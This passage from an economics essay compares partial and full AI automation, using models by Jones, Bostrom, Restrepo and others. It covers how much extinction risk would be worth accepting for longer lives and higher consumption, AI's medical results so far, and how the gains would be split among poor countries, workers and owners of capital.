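To check whether the result depends on this, Jones considers a simpler world in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling lifespans eventually doubles the population but doesn't keep it growing. With no discounting, the planner still accepts an extinction risk of up to 50%. Large risks can therefore be worth taking without endless population growth, although the 91% figure depends on that growth.

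The 30% cutoff holds even without births. Someone who cares only about their own life, discounts the future by 1% a year out of impatience and has a 1% yearly risk of dying would do the same calculation as Jones's planner.

### If partial automation lengthens lives too

Jones doesn't ask what happens if a society could get the same medical progress from partial automation, but his formula can answer this.

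At γ = 2, total welfare is 325 without AI and 467 with a singularity and halved mortality, which gives the cutoff of 30%. If partial automation halves mortality by itself and leaves consumption growing at 2%, welfare is 438. Going on to the singularity then adds only 29 units, and the cutoff falls to 6.1%. If partial automation also multiplies consumption by 3.6, the singularity adds only 8 units, and the cutoff falls to 1.7%. This is slightly lower than the 2.0% cutoff with no medical progress on either path, because people who live longer have more to lose.

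The next table shows what happens if partial automation provides only some of the medical progress. In every row, the singularity immediately raises life expectancy to 200 years. All gains from partial automation also arrive immediately, and consumption then grows at 2%.

| Life expectancy under partial automation | Yearly mortality | γ = 2, no level gain | γ = 2, 3.6-fold gain | γ = 1.5, 3.6-fold gain |
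|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 30% | 26% | 32% |
| 110 years | 0.91% | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| 133 years | 0.75% | 20% | 16% | 21% |
| 160 years | 0.625% | 14% | 9% | 15% |
| 200 years | 0.5% | 6% | 1.7% | 8% |

If partial automation delivers half of the fall in mortality, life expectancy reaches 133 years. After a 3.6-fold rise in consumption, a planner with γ = 2 would still accept a 16% risk of extinction to get the other half of the fall in mortality. The cutoff for acceptable risk returns to the low values in Jones's consumption-only model only if partial automation delivers nearly all of that fall.

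This matters even more to a patient planner. With Jones's very low discount rates, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 91% to 0.3% if partial automation halves mortality, even with no rise in consumption. If it delivers only half of that reduction, the cutoff is still 84%.

A society made richer by partial automation would have strong reasons to spend the money on medicine. At γ = 2, a 3.6-fold rise in consumption increases the value of a year of life from 6 to 24 years of consumption. Robert Hall and Jones argued in 2007 that this is why richer societies spend a growing share of their income on health. A partially automated society would put more effort into medical research than today's does, but that might not be enough to stop aging.

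### Bostrom's case for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes longer life a central reason to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive now (a "person-affecting" perspective), so extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive, and the loss of future generations doesn't count. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people die every day and, without radical medical progress, almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

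In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once or gives everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

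Bostrom's limit is so high because he assumes a 35-fold increase in remaining life and, in this first model, doesn't discount later years. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, Jones's planner would accept a risk of about 50% at γ = 2. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience, so the later centuries count for little.

A better quality of life raises the limit further. If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to 98.6% for the 1,400-year life and from 33% to 67% for the 20-year gain. But under Jones's utility function with γ = 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better, which would raise the limit for the 20-year gain to 43%. Any larger improvement would have to come from better health or new kinds of goods.

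Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Waiting makes the launch safer, but 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. In the version without discounting, the best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) × log(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly mortality before and after superintelligence. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. When research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%.

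The table gives the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at that rate of safety progress. Each row adds one assumption to the row above.

| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
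| Life becomes twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The last row allows for the possibility that ten more years matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises roughly with its length to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would accept a risk of death of up to about 40% to double it, but not the 50% risk of the coin toss. The same curve lowers the 97% limit in the simplest model only to 93%, because a life 35 times as long is still about 14 times as valuable.

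Some people think a life of about 70 years is complete and that living much longer adds little. This view would make superintelligence less urgent. Bostrom suspects the view mostly reflects the illness and loneliness that come with old age today. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

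He favors developing the technology quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into military programs or become permanent. He also says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out most of what people care about. Many people want humanity to continue after they die, and Haggstrom thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent.

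People who care even a little about future generations would wait much longer for superintelligence. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk today and 10% yearly safety progress, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months and still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

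Bostrom replied to his critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting perspective correct on its own, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside other moral views. He also argued that governments already do far more for living citizens than for people in the distant future. That fairly describes most public spending, but it doesn't follow that voters would be indifferent to human extinction as long as they had a good chance of a very long life.

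### Medical progress without superintelligence

The more important question for a society considering partial automation is what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for aging would greatly weaken the case for hurrying. Suppose people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today.

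He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. AI just short of superintelligence might produce new treatments, but these would still have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time would more likely be an increase, for instance because AI helped someone make a biological weapon.

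Several readers thought Bostrom had dismissed this possibility too quickly. One pointed out that he models safety progress with eight scenarios and several phases, but never estimates how likely it is that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. His main results therefore treat that chance as close to zero. Another reader said he had posed a false choice, because people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without making it fully general and autonomous.

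A defender answered that the paper does model a large fall in mortality before launch. In that scenario, the best waiting times increase, but not dramatically. This is partly because of discounting and partly because the paper assumes that most safety progress comes soon after the technology is ready. But the scenario doesn't show how likely such a fall in mortality is.

Including the missing probability can greatly lower the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model. If q is the chance that people now alive would get the 1,400-year life expectancy anyway, the highest acceptable risk is 97% × (1 − q), a formula that Bostrom doesn't give. It falls to 87% if q is 10% and to 49% if q is 50%.

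Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as a reason to pause as late as possible. This is also an argument for partial automation, since a society could stop developing AI once it greatly helps medical research.

His point about clinical trials also applies to superintelligence. His model lowers mortality as soon as superintelligence arrives, but the treatments it develops would still need testing and manufacturing. If the alternative is never building superintelligence, a ten-year delay lowers the 97% limit only to 96%. The delay matters much more in a comparison with narrower AI, because both kinds of AI would have to wait for many of the same trials.

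### What AI has contributed to medicine so far

Some of the best evidence on specialized AI comes from breast cancer screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or to screening in which AI helped radiologists read the scans. In results published in 2025, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. In follow-up results from 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can save radiologists time without making screening worse, but it has not yet shown that AI saves lives.

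The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug against it. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters with a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so larger trials have to confirm the result. Early signs of benefit often disappear. In 2025, Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped its treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after longer follow-up did not confirm the benefits it had hoped for.

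General-purpose AI can also propose treatments. In 2025, Google described a research assistant built on its Gemini model that suggested existing drugs for a type of leukemia. Some of these drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. General-purpose models have become much more capable since then, so this result is weak evidence of what they could do now. Using them this way is still partial automation as long as people run the experiments, treat the patients and make the important decisions.

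None of these results comes close to doubling life expectancy, but they show that AI can help with discovery and diagnosis long before it can run an economy. They also show why faster discovery doesn't produce equally fast medical progress. A trial has to last long enough for a disease to get better or worse, and a drug that works in cells may fail in people because nobody understands the disease well enough.

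Suppose it takes five years to discover a drug and seven to test it. AI tools that halved the discovery time would cut the total from 12 years to 9.5. A superintelligence that made discovery instant would cut it to seven, only 2.5 years less than with the tools. The gap would grow if each new treatment depended on what researchers learned from the last one, or if the superintelligence could simulate the human body well enough to replace some trials. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects very capable AI to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, as Haggstrom notes.

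Treatments for aging would be especially slow to test, because showing that people live to 150 would take generations. To test them faster, researchers would need early signs, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predict how long someone will live. More capable AI might help find these signs, but confirming that they predict lifespan would still require following people over time.

The extinction risk worth accepting for full automation depends on how much sooner it would lengthen lives than partial automation would. Suppose that full automation would bring a singularity and halve mortality immediately, while partial automation would multiply consumption by 3.6 now and halve mortality later. Under an extension of Jones's formula with γ = 2, the highest acceptable extinction risk for full automation is about 3% if partial automation takes 2.5 years longer to halve mortality, 10% if it takes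 20 years longer, and 26% if it never lengthens lives.

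## Who receives the gains: poor countries, workers and owners of capital

The calculations so far describe one average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. Most people in the world consume far less, so an extra dollar is worth more to them. At γ = 2, doubling consumption adds 0.5 units of utility a year for someone at the US average and 5 units for someone at a tenth of it. Each extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to the poorer person, but doubling their consumption takes a tenth as many dollars. At γ = 1.5, the doubling is worth about three times as much to the poorer person, and under logarithmic utility it is worth the same to both.

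At γ = 2, raising someone's consumption from $4,000 to about $4,440 a year adds as much utility as giving the average American infinite consumption. A small gain that reaches poor people can therefore add more welfare than explosive growth that doesn't reach them.

### A shared doubling or an explosion for the rich

In this illustrative example with invented numbers, one person in five consumes as much as the average American and the other four consume a tenth as much. Under partial automation, everyone's consumption doubles. Under full automation, the rich group's consumption rises a thousandfold and the poor group's by 20%. The table gives the average gain in utility per person, in years of today's average American consumption. The last column assumes that the rich group gives 1% of its new consumption to the poor group.

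| Curvature | Shared doubling | Explosion mainly for the rich | The same explosion with a 1% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.69 | 1.53 | 3.99 |
| γ = 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 3.79 |
| γ = 1.5 | 1.60 | 0.83 | 4.46 |
| γ = 2 | 4.10 | 1.53 | 7.89 |

The explosion produces more than 350 times as much output as the shared doubling, but it adds only about half as much welfare at γ = 1.5 and about the same amount at γ = 1.2. It adds clearly more welfare only when utility is close to logarithmic.

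This result reverses if the rich group transfers just 0.03% or so of its consumption after the explosion, which is enough to double the poor group's consumption. With a transfer of 1%, the explosion is far better than the shared doubling at every γ in the table. The ranking therefore depends much more on whether the rich share anything than on how large the explosion is.

### Poverty and the willingness to gamble

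Jones points out that people with low consumption, in poor countries or in the United States, should be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, compared with 6 for the average American. In Jones's first model, the poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while the average American would accept at most 1.7%. Under logarithmic utility, the two limits are nearly the same, at 1.9% and 1.7%.

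People can't choose their own level of extinction risk. If a few rich countries pursue full automation, people in poor countries face the same danger, whether or not they would share in the gains. If the rich countries stop at partial automation, poor countries may lose growth for which they would have accepted more risk.

Jones calibrates his utility function to the average American. At γ = 2, it implies that life is worse than death for the billions of people living on less than about $5,700 a year. Jones also notes, following the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life should never be worth less than the consumption in it, and the function violates this condition even at some higher incomes. The next table shows where the function violates each condition.

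| Curvature | Utility is negative below | A year of life is worth less than the consumption in it below |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | $100 | $270 |
| γ = 1.2 | $780 | $1,900 |
| γ = 1.5 | $2,500 | $5,600 |
| γ = 2 | $5,700 | $11,400 |
| γ = 3 | $11,100 | $19,200 |

This matters when a planner adds up welfare across the world. In the two-group example at γ = 2, the average utility of a year today is −1.2, so the planner would rate the present world as worse than an empty one. The planner would also count longer lives for the poor group as a loss. The planner's willingness to gamble would come partly from how much poor people could gain and partly from assigning their current lives a negative value.

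### Repairing the function

The simplest fix is to use a lower γ. At γ = 1.2, which is within the range the evidence supports, utility is positive above about $780 a year.

Another option is to keep γ = 2 for incomes above today's US average and use logarithmic utility below it. The two curves join smoothly, and the ceiling stays at 7. Life is then worth living above $100 a year, but doubling a poor person's consumption adds only 0.69 units instead of 5.

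A third fix applies Rosen's condition directly by replacing the curve below $11,400 with a straight line from zero, so that a year of life is always worth at least the consumption in it. The drawback is that an extra dollar is then worth the same to someone living on $400 as to someone living on $11,000.

Finally, one could keep γ = 2 everywhere and raise the constant ū until utility is zero at, say, $400 a year. This doesn't change any gain from consumption, but it makes life much more valuable relative to consumption. A year of an average American's life would be worth 99 years of consumption, or about $4 million, instead of the $250,000 that Jones derives from people's behavior. Growiec and Prettner's very low cutoffs have the same cause.

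The table shows how, at γ = 2, each repair changes the highest extinction risk worth accepting for an immediate singularity. It applies Jones's method to the two-group world and assumes 2% growth for anyone the singularity doesn't reach.

| Utility function | Everyone gains, from today | Everyone gains, after a shared 3.6-fold rise | Only the rich group gains, from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's, unrepaired | 59% | 16% | 3.3% |
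| Logarithmic below the US average | 28% | 14% | 2.0% |
| Straight line below $11,400 | 46% | 16% | 2.6% |
| Zero utility at $400 | 4.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Counting only the average American, the cutoff is 7.1% from today and 2.0% after a 3.6-fold rise. Under the first two repairs in the table, counting poor people raises both figures sharply, because the poor group still consumes only about a third of today's US average after a 3.6-fold rise. Stopping at partial automation then loses far more welfare than when only the average American is counted.

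That is true only if the poor group gains from the singularity. If only the rich group gains, the cutoff falls by more than 90% under every version of the function. The repairs imply different levels of acceptable risk, but under all of them the level depends heavily on who benefits.

### Wages while some tasks still need people

Under partial automation, people can earn a share of the gains by doing the work that machines can't. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect displaced workers to move into this work, where labor is scarce and well paid. The owners of AI gain most at first, so inequality rises. But as AI becomes abundant, its share of income shrinks toward zero, and inequality falls back toward its earlier level.

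In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, labor does best if people permanently keep some tasks. Machines then become so plentiful that capital's share of income falls to zero, as they explained in a February 2026 talk. If people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, capital's share stays near one third. If machines take over every task, labor's share falls to zero.

These are long-run results, and workers could do much worse during the transition. Jones and Tonetti's production function illustrates this for their case of automated cognitive work, with σ = 0.3 and cognitive workers, other workers and capital each initially receiving a third of income. If nobody changes jobs, the other workers' pay rises by 78% and cognitive workers earn nothing. If all the cognitive workers move into the remaining jobs, output rises by almost half, as calculated earlier, but the average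 wage falls by 63% because there are too many workers for the available buildings and machines.

If investors then add capital until its return is back to normal, output and wages both rise to 2.7 times their level before automation. The initial fall in wages would probably be smaller than 63%, because lower wages would lead firms to move some tasks back from machines to workers. Still, the same partial automation could make workers much poorer for a while and much richer later, depending on how fast investment follows.

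Average pay can also hide losses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that workers whom AI can replace lose in absolute terms as AI improves, while those whose work complements it gain. In the model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), total labor income can fall near full automation even while average pay in the surviving jobs rises, because fewer jobs remain.

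### Wages when machines can do everything

Once machines can do every job, employers no longer have to pay a worker more than it would cost to replace that worker with a computer. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, builds a model around this limit. Each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing power to replicate, and computing power grows without end. Eventually computers do at least some of every kind of work that growth depends on, and output becomes

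Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and A is output per unit of computing power. Before full automation, adding computers makes workers more productive. After full automation, total output is just the sum of what people and computers each produce, so adding computers no longer raises wages.

If replacing an accountant takes computing power that rents for $60,000 a year, the accountant earns at most $60,000, however large the economy becomes. Output grows as fast as computing power, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. That share is at most H/(Q + H), where Q is the available computing power and H is the amount needed to replace all human work. People whose work isn't worth automating earn less than it would cost to replace them.

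Total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines sending 1% of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise output, so these workers must already earn at least as much in total as they would produce in the zone. The argument fails if workers need something scarce that AI also uses, such as land or energy. It also covers only total wages, so some workers can still lose.

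The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages never fall. If computing power is plentiful but firms lack the know-how to automate, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Workers whose jobs are automated last earn a large premium until those jobs are automated too.

In this model, full automation gives people who own no capital a one-time rise in wages and no growth after that. By Jones's method with γ = 2, their wages must at least double for this to be as good as ordinary 2% growth. To match partial automation that raises wages 3.6-fold and lets them keep growing at 2%, they must rise 7.2-fold. Restrepo proves only that total wages don't fall.

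When Restrepo adds automated research to his model, output grows faster than computing power but explodes only if computing power does. His equations also imply that wages rise as fast as technology improves, a result he doesn't discuss. If computing power grows by 30% a year and ideas get harder to find as quickly as Jones and Tonetti assume, output grows by 40% a year and wages by 10%. Labor's share still goes to zero, but at γ = 2 a worker with no capital would get about two thirds of the extra welfare that an immediate singularity could add to ordinary growth. This would not hold if new ideas also kept reducing the computing power needed to replace a person.

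Labor keeps part of total income if machines remain unable to do some essential physical work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from the observation that moving and handling objects are harder for machines than reasoning. In his example, computers take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and in between labor receives half of all income. The dates are based on a guess that physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work.

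### How much redistribution would be enough

Fast growth makes it cheap to protect workers from losses. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) calculates how far labor's share of income could fall before workers as a group earned less than they would without AI. If growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, that share can fall from 60% to 28% within ten years. In the blog's most extreme scenario, labor's share falls to 22.9%, and a transfer of 5.3% of GDP makes up workers' loss.

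But that transfer only brings workers up to the income they would have had without AI, so their welfare gain is zero. Doubling that income would take a transfer of about a third of GDP and, at γ = 2, would give workers half of the possible welfare gain. The share needed falls over time if growth stays this fast.

Existing ownership of capital would spread some of the gains to poorer households, but only if growth were explosive. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, reports that the poorer half of US households own less than 3% of wealth. Suppose they own 2.5% and all income goes to capital. Their average income would be 50 times today's US average if the economy were a thousand times larger, but a quarter of today's average if it were five times larger. Redistribution is therefore most urgent if full automation arrives without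 a growth explosion. Many households own nothing and would need help in either case.

Taxes on wages pay for much of today's redistribution, and Korinek and Lockwood warn in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that this revenue may shrink just when people need it most. Growiec and colleagues conclude that under full automation only policies that share the income from capital, including computers and robots, can reduce inequality for long. A government could tax capital and pay everyone a basic income, or give everyone an unsellable stake in companies. The stakes would grow automatically with the capital stock. Either policy would work better with international coordination, because owners could otherwise move their capital abroad.

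A society that stopped at partial automation could gain more welfare from redistribution than from explosive growth that benefits only the rich. In the two-group example, suppose everyone's consumption has risen 3.6-fold and γ = 2. If nothing were lost in the transfer, moving a fifth of the rich group's consumption to the poor group would then add 13 times as much welfare as giving the rich group infinite consumption.

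### How the gains are spreading so far

AI has reached poorer countries unusually quickly. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months. The report predicts large benefits from "small AI", cheap tools that work over basic phones and provide expert advice where experts are scarce. AI weather forecasts already help farmers decide what to plant. These tools only partially automate work, so poor countries could benefit without waiting for the most general systems.

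The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in developing countries meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries. It also estimates that 4.5% of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. If AI made the improved jobs 20% more productive and consumption rose in proportion, the welfare gain at γ = 2 would be almost nine times as large for someone in a developing country who consumes a tenth of the US average as for an average American.

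These are estimates of what could happen, and unreliable electricity, weak schools and a lack of data in local languages could all prevent it. A few companies in a few countries also control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centers. A farmer who gets a better forecast under partial automation keeps most of the benefit, but under full automation income would go to whoever owned the computers. Growiec and colleagues note that people in a country whose AI belongs to foreigners would be no more able to share in its income than if the AI owned itself.

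Within the United States, the evidence is mixed on which workers gain most from AI. Barr reports that 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school education or less. In an experiment with college-educated professionals, however, AI cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40% and helped the weakest writers most. As of July 2026, Barr saw little evidence of job losses across the whole economy, but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations. All of this evidence concerns AI as a tool for workers, so it is of little use in predicting who would gain once most income came from owning machines.
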